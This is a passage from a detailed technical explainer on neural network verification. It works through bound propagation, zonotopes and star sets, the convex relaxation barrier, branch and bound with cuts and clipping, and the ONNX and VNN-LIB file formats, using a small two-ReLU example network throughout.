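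The remaining error comes from bounding each ReLU's input separately. In the ramp example, the inputs of the two ReLUs are x and x − 0.5, so the pair always lies on the line segment from (−1, −1.5) to (1, 0.5). The separate ranges form a rectangle around that segment, and α-CROWN's lines have to hold everywhere in the rectangle. At the corner (1, −1.5), which no x can produce, a − b is 1. The bound y ≤ 0.5 is true on the segment but false at this corner, so α-CROWN cannot use it.

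### Why these methods suit graphics processors

Computing backward bounds consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, with a choice between two lines that depends only on the sign of a coefficient. The network's layers determine the order of the operations, which is the same for every query, so a GPU can work on many input regions at once. The α,β-CROWN team wrote its bounding library in PyTorch, a standard library for training networks, which also computes the gradients for the slopes.

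Simplex has to make its pivots one after another, and two queries on the same network can need entirely different pivots. Finding the tightest range for each neuron by linear programming also means solving two programmes per neuron. Chiu and colleagues report that bound propagation scales to networks with millions of neurons.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry in the 2026 competition, gives a rough idea of how much bounds can prove without case splitting. It first looks for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, which moves the input step by step towards a violation while keeping it inside the allowed region. It then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, which adds case splitting and other refinements.

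That is 27%, which probably understates what the bounds can do on ordinary queries. To make the tests harder, three image benchmarks exclude queries that plain CROWN or a similar method could prove. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, so some of its attempts may have run out of time.

### Zonotopes

CROWN works backwards from the output, while other verifiers carry a set of possible values forwards through the network, one layer at a time. PyRAT and CORA mainly use zonotopes, which describe every neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, each ranging from −1 to 1. Weighted sums of these expressions have the same form, so linear layers cause no error. A neuron's range is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, which can be calculated without a solver.

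For an unstable ReLU, a zonotope needs upper and lower lines with the same slope, λ = u/(u − l). The lines enclose a strip of constant height, and a new symbol represents the position within the strip. For the ramp:

x = ε₁
a = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂
b = 0.0625 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.1875ε₃
y = a − b = 0.1875 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ − 0.1875ε₃

The output is at most 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.875. This is tighter than the interval bound because a and b share the symbol ε₁, and part of it cancels in the subtraction. But the equal slopes rule out α = 0.5 for the lower line of b, which would have given a bound of 0.75.

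Salman and colleagues note that CROWN and DeepPoly can do better than zonotope methods because they choose the lower slope freely. The ramp is an exception if CROWN uses its default slope. CORA processes many zonotopes at once on a GPU, and PyRAT has several kinds of zonotope for different network architectures.

### Star sets

NNV and nnenum use star sets, which also describe each neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared variables. These variables must satisfy a list of linear constraints, whereas the symbols of a zonotope vary independently. A star set can therefore represent any convex region with flat sides.

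Star sets can therefore handle an unstable ReLU in two ways. The approximate method adds a variable for the ReLU's output and constrains it with the three sides of the triangle. For the ramp, the final set has the same constraints as the linear programme above, so the bound is again 0.75. The exact method divides the set into active and inactive parts, which amounts to case splitting.

The drawback is that finding the range of a neuron now takes linear programming. NNV and nnenum run their proofs on CPUs, and both reduce the work by using sets that are faster to compute with. In the 2026 competition, NNV first searched for counterexamples by simulation, then tried a coarse star-set approximation, then a tighter one that starts with zonotopes, and used the exact method only at the end. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition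 (VNN-COMP 2025)* that nnenum also combines stars with zonotopes and has preliminary support for bounds like those of DeepPoly and CROWN.

### Sigmoid and softmax

Linear bounds can enclose any activation function that a verifier can place between two lines, so the exponentials that linear arithmetic cannot express are no obstacle here. The sigmoid curve bends upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If the input range is entirely positive, the line through the curve's two endpoints lies below it and any tangent lies above it. For inputs between 0 and 2, for example,

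0.5 + 0.190x ≤ σ(x) ≤ 0.535 + 0.197x,

and the two lines are never more than 0.05 apart. For a negative range, the roles of the two lines are reversed. If the range includes zero, the upper line can start at the left endpoint and touch the curve further right, and the lower line can start at the right endpoint and touch it further left. If there is no such point of contact inside the range, the line through the endpoints serves instead. The same construction works for tanh.

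Softmax has several inputs and takes more steps. One way to write its i-th output is

1 / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ − xᵢ),

which a verifier can break into differences, exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal. The differences and the sum are already linear. The exponential, and the reciprocal of a positive number, both bend upwards, so a tangent bounds them from below and the line through the endpoints bounds them from above. Each step adds its own error. PyRAT supports both sigmoid and softmax.

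### The convex relaxation barrier

In 2019, Salman and colleagues asked whether improving these fast methods would be enough. They showed that intervals, zonotopes, CROWN and several others are all special cases of one framework, which relaxes each activation function separately. For ReLU networks, the tightest possible bound in this framework comes from using the triangles and solving linear programmes to find the range of every hidden neuron and then bound the output. They also proved that methods based on the dual problem, a second optimisation problem derived from the original, cannot give tighter bounds for ReLU and other common activations.

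They then calculated this best bound on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 CPU-years. Their main measure was the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either as given or after an allowed change. A relaxation gives an upper limit on this error, because every image it cannot prove robust counts as an error. A mixed-integer solver, limited to an hour per image, gave the exact error, or a range where it ran out of time.

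The table shows results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on MNIST in different ways. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Allowed change per pixel | Robust error from the exact solver | Limit from linear programming | Limit from fast bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
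| on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| to suit the relaxation | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first row, full linear programming removed between 35% and 40% of the error of the fast bounds, but it took an enormous amount of computing time and the resulting bound was still about twice the true value. Salman and colleagues called this limit on tightness the convex relaxation barrier.

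In a second test, they measured the largest change that each method could prove harmless. On MNIST, for ordinary networks and those trained on adversarial examples, the smallest harmful change that an attack had found was 1.5 to 5 times as large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times as large. This test used only ten images from each set, and part of the gap may exist because the attack can miss smaller harmful changes.

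The last row of the table shows that the size of the gap depends on how the network was trained. A network trained to suit the relaxation is much easier to verify, although this can reduce its accuracy. The version trained for changes of 0.3 misclassified 39% of unaltered test images. Even intervals can work well with the right training. Salman and colleagues cite a 2018 result in which carefully tuned interval training gave the best verified accuracy of its time.

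### Relaxing several neurons together

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) trace methods that relax several neurons together back to k-ReLU, a 2019 method that encloses up to k unstable ReLUs in a single set.

This is enough to prove the ramp claim. As x rises from −1 to 1, the point (x, a, b) moves in straight lines between four corners:

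(−1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0.5).

The smallest convex set around this path has the same four corners. A linear expression such as y = a − b reaches its maximum over such a set at a corner, and its values at these corners are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. So y is at most 0.5, which is its true maximum. The set excludes the point x = 0.5, a = 0.75, b = 0, which the separate triangles allowed even though the network can't produce it.

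Large groups of neurons need many more constraints, and Mao and colleagues note that multi-neuron relaxations take significantly more computation to solve. Many verifiers therefore add only selected multi-neuron constraints, as cutting planes. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier differently, by relaxing each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. This method still handles one ReLU at a time, but it can use the ranges of the individual inputs. In the paper's experiments, a fast method based on this idea did better than the best possible triangle-based method. The idea would not help with the ramp, where each ReLU has only one input.

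### Perturbations that are not boxes

Geometric loss is especially large if the property limits the Euclidean size of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The allowed inputs then form a ball, but α-CROWN encloses the inputs of each ReLU layer in a box. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the factor is 28.

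*SDP-CROWN* (2025) draws lines that only have to hold inside the ball. Two ReLUs are enough to show the gain. Since max(0, x) = (x + |x|)/2,

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2.

If x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, the last term can reach 1, but if they lie in a disc of radius 1, it can reach only √2/2, or about 0.71. For the disc, a linear upper bound can therefore use a constant that is smaller by a factor of √2, and with n neurons the factor can be as large as √n. SDP-CROWN derives these linear bounds from semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices and is precise when input changes are limited by Euclidean distance. Used directly, semidefinite programming is too slow for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons, but SDP-CROWN adds only one parameter per layer and keeps the speed of bound propagation.

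SDP-CROWN can lose its advantage after the first layer. A weight matrix turns the input ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in a larger ellipsoid aligned with the axes. If the tilted ellipsoid is narrow, the enclosure is very loose. The method worked well mainly on networks trained to keep their outputs from changing quickly as the input changes.

Chiu and colleagues instead keep the tilted shape as a constraint on the ReLUs' inputs. In the ramp example, this would keep the segment and discard the impossible parts of the rectangle. For Euclidean changes, the description is exact at the first layer, but errors from earlier layers carry over into later ones. Chiu and colleagues also tune the slope of the upper line, which SDP-CROWN takes from the box. They replace the matrix condition that takes the most computation with a stricter one that a GPU can check quickly.

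They tested this on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without the special training. They report that verified accuracy improved by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The results apply to Euclidean changes, whereas most competition benchmarks use boxes.

### A limit for every convex relaxation

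Despite the exact result for the ramp, Mao and colleagues prove that grouping more neurons together does not always remove the error. They give a small network on which error remains even with the strongest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which encloses all the neurons of a layer in the smallest convex set.

The network has two inputs between −1 and 1. Its first hidden layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

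and the remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) give (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0) and (0, 2). A convex set that contains both points must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. But no input produces (1, 1). Whenever u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is at most 1, and the true minimum of the output is 1. A verifier that uses this relaxation could not prove even that the output is always at least 0.5.

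Mao and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large, even if the relaxation covers any fixed number of consecutive layers or the network uses sigmoid or tanh.

They also identify two ways to make multi-neuron relaxations exact. One is to rewrite the network with additional ReLUs, without changing the function it computes. The number of ReLUs needed grows only polynomially, whereas no such rewriting would make single-neuron relaxations exact. The other is to divide the input region into convex pieces and bound the output on each. Multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones to become exact, but on a network like this one they still have to split the region.

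## How do verifiers reach a definite answer when the bounds are too loose?

α-CROWN proves that the ramp's output is at most 0.75, which does not settle the claim that it is at most 0.6. Complete verifiers close such gaps by branch and bound, a method from optimisation. They divide the query into smaller cases, on which the bounds are tighter, until they have proved every case or found a counterexample. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, set out the method for networks in a general form and showed that several existing verifiers were versions of it.

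The verifier first adds a final layer that turns the property into one number, the margin, which is negative if the property fails. For the ramp, the margin is 0.6 − y. If a property has several conditions, the margin is the smallest of their individual margins, which a few extra ReLUs can compute. The verifier then works through a list of cases that initially contains only the whole query:

1. **Attack.** It takes a case from the list and looks for an input with a negative margin, by random sampling or by gradient steps. If it finds one, it returns sat.
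2. **Bound.** It calculates a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is above zero, the case contains no counterexample and the verifier discards it.
3. **Split.** Otherwise it chooses a ReLU or an input, divides the case in two and adds both parts to the list.
4. **Repeat.** It returns to the first step until the list is empty, and then returns unsat.

In the ramp example, the attack finds no counterexample and the bound is too loose to prove the claim, so the verifier splits on ReLU(x). The relaxation includes b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5, so y is at most 0 in the inactive case and at most 0.5 in the active case, which proves the claim after one split. Splitting always ends because a network has finitely many ReLUs, but it can produce exponentially many cases. The method is fast only if the bounds settle most cases after a few splits.

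### Splitting on ReLUs or on inputs

A verifier can also split an input's interval in half. This narrows the ranges of neurons in every layer, and each half is again a box, so both halves contain inputs. Splitting on a ReLU makes that neuron exactly linear in each case, but it may create a case that no input satisfies. For the ramp, halving the interval from −1 to 1 gives the same two cases as splitting on ReLU(x), because x is the only input.

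Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Halving each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network gives 32 boxes, while halving each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image gives about 10²³⁶. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) splits only on ReLUs for this reason.

The best choice of split depends on more than the number of inputs. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) built small networks with 5 to 25 inputs and strongly correlated neurons within each layer. Input splitting did worst on these networks, and a mixed-integer solver did best. Current verifiers use both input and ReLU splits. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT splits on inputs for smaller networks and on ReLUs for larger ones, while CORA splits on both at once.

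### Choosing what to split

Splitting the wrong ReLU can double the number of cases without improving the bound. For example, the verifier might split ReLU(x − 0.5) but keep the initial triangle relaxation of a = ReLU(x), which gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2.

- If ReLU(x − 0.5) is inactive, then b = 0 and x ≤ 0.5, so y ≤ (x + 1)/2 ≤ 0.75.
- If it is active, then b = x − 0.5 and x ≥ 0.5, so y ≤ 1 − x/2 ≤ 0.75.

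Both cases have the same bound as the original query.

A verifier could try every possible split and keep the best, but this takes too long on a large network. BaBSR, a rule from the 2019 paper, estimates the benefit of splitting on each ReLU from a single backward pass. For a ReLU with input range [l, u] and bias d, let λ = u/(u − l), and let c be the coefficient of its output in a quick bound, positive if the bound uses the ReLU's upper line. The score is

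s = | min(λcd, (λ − 1)cd) − λl · max(0, c) |.

The quantity −λl is the height of the triangle's upper line at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. The score is therefore high if the triangle is loose and the looseness affects the output. ReLU(x) has λ = 0.5, c = 1 and d = 0, so its score is 0.5. ReLU(x − 0.5) has λ = 0.25, c = −1 and d = −0.5, so its score is 0.375. BaBSR chooses ReLU(x), which is the split that proves the claim.

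BaBSR's estimate assumes that a split leaves the other neurons unchanged, which is why it worked badly on the correlated networks. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) takes a few candidate splits from BaBSR, calculates the bounds that each would produce and chooses the best.

Bunel and colleagues compared verifiers on an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and a reduced version with 1,226. Reluplex, Planet and two other programs that split on ReLUs could not solve even the easier queries within 100 seconds. BaBSR performed better than a mixed-integer solver on the larger network, but the solver did slightly better on the hardest queries for the reduced one. They suspect that the score BaBSR uses to choose which ReLU to split becomes unreliable after many splits. On the larger network, each linear programme took over five seconds, so BaBSR probably never made enough splits for this to happen.

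### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer solver accepts linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. To describe an unstable ReLU with input z and output a, it needs one extra variable δ, which is 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the constraints force a = 0 and z ≤ 0, so the ReLU is inactive. If δ = 1, they force a = z and z ≥ 0, so it is active. The solver runs its own branch and bound, in which fixing δ is the same as splitting on the ReLU.

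To bound a case, the solver lets each undecided δ take any value between 0 and 1. As δ rises, the limit uδ rises and the limit z − l(1 − δ) falls. The output a can be largest where they are equal, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l), and there

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the top side of Planet's triangle, and a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z are the other two, so the relaxation of the mixed-integer encoding is exactly the triangle. For ReLU(x) at x = 0.5, setting δ = 0.75 allows a = 0.75, although the true value is 0.5. The same false value keeps the ramp's bound at 0.75.

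The result depends on how tight the bounds l and u are. If a large constant M replaces both −l and u, the top of the triangle becomes a ≤ (z + M)/2. The 2017 Reluplex comparison used this weaker encoding for Gurobi. When Bunel and colleagues tested several encodings on ACAS Xu, the solver was much slower with bounds from interval arithmetic than with the tighter bounds from Planet's relaxation.

The encoding is still in use. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, passes smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver, along with ranges computed by α-CROWN.

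### Reluplex and Planet as branch and bound

Reluplex and Planet were designed as SMT solvers, but both divide a query by fixing ReLU states and use a relaxation to discard cases. Reluplex's repairs correspond to the attack step, since they search for a counterexample. Bunel and colleagues compared the two programs with the mixed-integer method MIPplanet and three new methods of their own. The table gives the average time per case on 20 ACAS Xu queries.

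| Method | How it bounds a case | What it splits on | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | triangles, drawn once | ReLUs, with no ranking | 0.0015 |
| MIPplanet | mixed-integer relaxation with Planet's ranges | the variables δ | 0.017 |
| Reluplex | a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u | ReLUs that it has repaired often | 0.30 |
| reluBaB | triangles, redrawn for each case | ReLUs, with no ranking | 1.69 |
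| BaB | triangles, redrawn for each case | the input with the widest interval | 2.11 |
| BaBSB | triangles, redrawn for each case | the input with the best estimated gain | 1.81 |

The main test used 188 ACAS Xu queries, with one processor core and up to two hours for each. Reluplex, the best of the existing programs, solved 79.26% of them. BaBSB solved 98.40% within one hour and reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. It took six times as long as Reluplex on each case but needed far fewer cases.

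Planet and reluBaB use the same kind of split and the same relaxation, but reluBaB solved many more queries because it recalculates the neurons' ranges after each split. BaBSB differs from BaB only in how it chooses which input to split, and this change reduced the number of cases by a factor of ten. Splitting on inputs instead of ReLUs made little difference by itself.

Part of the gap may come from the software. Reluplex and Planet used the linear programming solver GLPK, while the other methods used Gurobi, which may be faster. On the other hand, Reluplex and Planet were written in C++ and the new methods in Python.

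Bounds that took a lot of computation were a disadvantage on easier problems. The CollisionDetection set has 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Reluplex, Planet and MIPplanet solved them very quickly, while reluBaB was much slower. ReluBaB also solved none of the MNIST queries in the 2019 tests, because recalculating every range by linear programming took too long on networks of that size.

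A third set, PCAMNIST, contains 27 networks that decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Bunel and colleagues varied the number of inputs, the depth, the width and the margin by which the property held or failed. No method solved more than half of the queries. Small margins, wide layers and many inputs made the queries harder for nearly every method, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the queries rather than from a particular algorithm.

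### Comparison with DPLL(T)

A ReLU split in branch and bound corresponds to a guess in DPLL(T), and computing a bound corresponds to calling the theory solver. But a theory solver returns only yes or no, whereas a bound measures how close a case is to being proved, so branch and bound can use it to choose the next case and the next split. DPLL(T) also learns a clause from each conflict, while basic branch and bound discards a proved case without recording why it contains no counterexample.

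If a conflict does not depend on the earlier splits, its clause also applies in other parts of the search, where basic branch and bound has to rediscover the conflict. Clauses are less useful with input splits, because a conflict that depends on the limits of one box does not apply to others.

Good bounds make up for much of the lack of conflict analysis. With them, a verifier can discard a case before the search reaches the conflict, and if the conflict does recur, recalculating the bounds may be enough to rule it out. Bunel and colleagues note that Reluplex and Planet both analyse conflicts, yet the new methods, which relied on better bounds and splits, solved more ACAS Xu queries. This suggests that bounds mattered more there than the kind of conflict analysis in those programs, although the different linear programming solvers make the comparison uncertain.

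Clause learning can still help a verifier, as PICID's gains over Marabou suggest, and it can be combined with fast bounds, as in NeuralSAT.

### Split constraints without linear programming

The 2017 methods solved linear programmes for every case, which became the bottleneck on larger networks. CROWN calculates bounds much faster but cannot make full use of a split. If ReLU(x − 0.5) is inactive, CROWN can set b to 0, which gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2. This case contains only inputs up to 0.5, but CROWN takes the maximum over the whole interval from −1 to 1 and gets 1. A linear programme would include the constraint x ≤ 0.5 and get 0.75.

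Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this problem with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to move a constraint into the expression being bounded. In this case x − 0.5 is never positive, so −β(x − 0.5) is never negative for any β ≥ 0. Adding it to an upper bound gives another valid upper bound:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − β(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − β)x + 0.5 + 0.5β.

Over the interval from −1 to 1, this is at most |0.5 − β| + 0.5 + 0.5β. With β = 0 the bound is 1, as in CROWN, and with β = 0.5 it is 0.75, as in the linear programme.

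In a deeper network, the verifier adds such a term for each split neuron as it works backwards through the layers. The term only changes a coefficient, so the calculation remains a series of matrix multiplications that a GPU can run for many cases at once. The verifier uses gradient steps to tune the multipliers β and the slopes α together. It can stop at any time, because every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. Wang and colleagues prove that the best α and β give the same bound as the linear programme with the same neuron ranges.

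The multipliers also detect contradictory cases. If ReLU(x) is inactive and ReLU(x − 0.5) is active, then x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. The output is y = −(x − 0.5), and adding both constraints with the same multiplier gives

y ≤ −(x − 0.5) − βx + β(x − 0.5) = −(x − 0.5) − 0.5β.

As β grows, the limit falls below any number, so the verifier can discard the case. Plain CROWN cannot do this, and earlier verifiers based on it still needed a linear programming solver to be complete. The multipliers make splitting on ReLUs complete without that solver.

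#### The speed-ups of 2021

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on three CIFAR-10 networks with 100 queries each and a one-hour limit. The table shows average times, with the share of queries that timed out in brackets.

| Method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programming | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| Fast-and-Complete: CROWN on a GPU, without split constraints | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
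| β-CROWN with BaBSR splits | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN with FSB splits | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

With FSB, β-CROWN was on average 20 to 480 times as fast as the method that used linear programming. These averages probably understate the difference because the time limit cuts off the slowest runs. Wang and colleagues report speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude, but they took the other methods' results from earlier publications, and a GPU accounts for part of the gain.

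β-CROWN was faster even though it examined many more cases. On the base network it averaged about 208,000 per query, compared with 1,021 for the linear programming method. That is roughly 1,760 cases per second instead of one every two seconds or so. In 2017, spending more time on each case had been the better strategy, but running the bounds on a GPU made it practical to examine a very large number of cases.

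Splitting with these fast bounds also verified more images than tighter relaxations did without splitting. On a small convolutional MNIST network, CROWN alone verified 15.8% of 1,000 images, and PRIMA, a multi-neuron relaxation, verified 59.8%. With splitting, β-CROWN verified 72.7%, and known counterexamples meant that no method could verify more than 73.2%. On another MNIST network, a semidefinite method verified 43.4% of images and took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN verified 70.5% and averaged 21 seconds per image.

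### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that every true behaviour of the network satisfies but some false behaviours in the relaxation do not. For the ramp, one such cut is

3a − 2b ≤ x + 1.

The cut holds at x = −1, 0, 0.5 and 1, and both sides are linear between neighbouring points, so it holds throughout the interval. The false point x = 0.5, a = 0.75, b = 0 violates it, because the left side is 2.25 and the right side is 1.5. Subtracting b from both sides gives 3y ≤ x + 1 − b. Since b ≥ x − 0.5, the right side is at most 1.5, so y is at most 0.5, which proves the claim without a split.

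Verifiers can include a cut in the bound calculation with a multiplier, just as β-CROWN includes a split. GCP-CROWN does this for general cuts, which a mixed-integer solver can supply. BICCOS derives its cuts from conflicts found during the search, which brings a form of clause learning into branch and bound. If neurons 1 and 2 cannot both be active while neuron 3 is inactive, for example, the variables from the mixed-integer encoding must satisfy

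δ₁ + δ₂ + (1 − δ₃) ≤ 2.

A clause only takes effect once the search has fixed enough neurons, but an inequality can tighten the relaxation earlier, though not always. In the ramp, ReLU(x − 0.5) can be active only if ReLU(x) is too, so δ for ReLU(x − 0.5) cannot exceed δ for ReLU(x). The false point already satisfies this inequality, with δ equal to 0 for ReLU(x − 0.5) and 0.75 for ReLU(x), so the bound stays at 0.75.

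*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on the same hardware. For an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, β-CROWN verified 71.0% of images, GCP-CROWN 71.5% and BICCOS 76.0%. The upper limit on the share that could be verified was 76.5%. On the competition benchmark oval22, both kinds of cut raised the number of solved queries from 20 to 25 out of 30, but GCP-CROWN took about twice as long per solved query as β-CROWN or BICCOS.

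### Splitting other functions

A verifier can split a sigmoid's input range at some point s, into z ≤ s and z ≥ s, even though the sigmoid doesn't have two linear states. For an input between 0 and 2, the two lines that enclose the sigmoid are up to 0.05 apart. If the verifier splits at 1 and draws new lines in each half, the largest gap falls to about 0.012. The curve never becomes exactly linear, so the verifier may have to split the same neuron many times, and it may never finish if the property holds with no margin.

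α,β-CROWN uses a method called GenBaB for splits of this kind. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a small vision transformer, an image classifier that contains softmax, with about 76,000 parameters. The verifier proved 59% of the queries, compared with an upper limit of 100%.

### Tightening the ranges after a split

reluBaB outperformed Planet because it recalculated every neuron's range after each split, but this takes a lot of computation on large networks. β-CROWN can in theory tighten these ranges too, but in practice implementations keep the ranges from the start of the run and improve only the final bound. As a result, a split on ReLU(x − 0.5) can leave the ramp's bound at 0.75.

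Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, uses the constraints from a split to shrink the input region. In the inactive case, x ≤ 0.5 shortens the interval to [−1, 0.5]. The triangle for ReLU(x) then gives a ≤ (x + 1)/3, so y is at most 0.5. In the active case, the interval becomes [0.5, 1], ReLU(x) is always active, and y = 0.5. The split now proves the claim, though it did not help with the old ranges.

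Bounds on the output can also shrink the region left to check. CROWN's bound y ≤ (x + 1)/2 proves the claim wherever x ≤ 0.2, which leaves only the interval from 0.2 to 1. ReLU(x) is active there and y is at most 0.5, so no split is needed. The slope that gives the best overall bound would not have helped, because it produces the constant bound 0.75, which does not prove the claim for any x.

Zhou and colleagues use two versions of this idea. Relaxed clipping uses a simple formula to find the smallest box around the remaining inputs, then updates the neurons' ranges from stored linear bounds. On one network, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds to recalculate the bounds. Complete clipping uses the exact remaining region, including any sloping edges, to tighten the ranges of selected neurons. It adjusts one multiplier at a time and took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared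 with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi limited to ten simplex steps.

The table shows the number of cases on three benchmarks that use input splitting, with total times in brackets.

| Benchmark | Without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million (150 s) | 1.5 million (169 s) |
| lsnc (neural controllers) | 142.3 million | 66.4 million (98 s) | 5.3 million (84 s) |
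| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.3 million (1,166 s) | 2.1 million (2,846 s) |

On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% but was only 14% faster than relaxed clipping. On nn4sys it took more than twice as long, because it removed few additional cases. It helped most on very hard problems. For a controller that keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, the verifier without clipping failed to finish in three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours, and complete clipping took 22 hours to work through over a billion cases. With a larger region of starting states, only complete clipping finished.

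The gains were smaller on image classifiers, where the verifier splits on ReLUs. The next table gives the number of queries proved.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Clipping helped more than cuts on the two largest benchmarks, but on cifar100-2024 the best combination still left 37 queries undecided. On the vision transformer, clipping raised the share of proved queries only from 59% to 61%, although it halved the average time per query.

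## How are networks and properties written down for a verifier?

Every method described so far starts from a precise claim about the network, such as "y is at most 0.6". Such claims are often easy to write for ordinary software. A programmer can define a sorted list in one line of logic and then prove that a sorting routine always produces one. Cordeiro and colleagues note, however, that people usually turn to machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm that connects them. Nobody can state in logic which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, so nobody can write the query "is there a picture of a pedestrian that the network misses?" Verifiers check substitute properties for networks of this kind.

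### Three kinds of property

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the properties into geometric properties, hyper-properties and domain-specific properties. In the formulas below, x₀ is a chosen input, f and g are networks, and f₁ is the ACAS Xu score for "clear of conflict".

| Kind | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | local robustness | for all x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ f gives x and x₀ the same label |
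| Geometric | local equivalence | for all x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − g(x)‖∞ ≤ δ |
| Hyper-property | global robustness | for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ δ |
| Domain-specific | ACAS Xu Property 3 | for all x: l ≤ x ≤ u ⇒ min(f₂(x), …, f₅(x)) < f₁(x) |

Geometric properties are stated in terms of distances between inputs and between outputs, without reference to what the numbers mean. Local robustness does not require a definition of a pedestrian, because it starts from one picture that a person has already labelled. Equivalence compares two networks, such as the same network before and after retraining. A weaker version of equivalence compares only the classes they predict.

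Hyper-properties have to hold for every input, not just near known data. Elsewhere in computer science, the term means a property that compares several runs of a program. Global robustness fits that definition because it compares the outputs at two inputs that can both vary. The ramp satisfies global robustness with δ = ε because its slope never exceeds 1.

Confidence-based robustness allows x and x′ to have different labels, but only if they are close to the boundary between classes. A global property that always required the same label would be useless, because any classifier that outputs more than one label would violate it. The prediction changes somewhere on the line between two inputs with different labels, and points on either side of that change can be arbitrarily close together.

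Domain-specific properties depend on the inputs having a known meaning, which a single pixel lacks. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software could specify what the network should advise when an intruder is straight ahead because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds.

### One file for the network, one for the property

A verifier reads the network and the property from separate files. For example, the command for the NeVer2 verifier takes `model.onnx`, `property.vnnlib` and a choice of algorithm, according to its manual page *Command-line interface*.

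ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores a network as a graph of operations together with the weights. The ramp needs four operations: multiply x by the weights 1 and 1, add the biases 0 and −0.5, apply ReLU to both results, then subtract the second result from the first.

VNN-LIB is the language of the property file. In version 1.0, names that begin with X stand for the network's inputs and names that begin with Y for its outputs. The assertions for the ramp are:

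```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.6))
```

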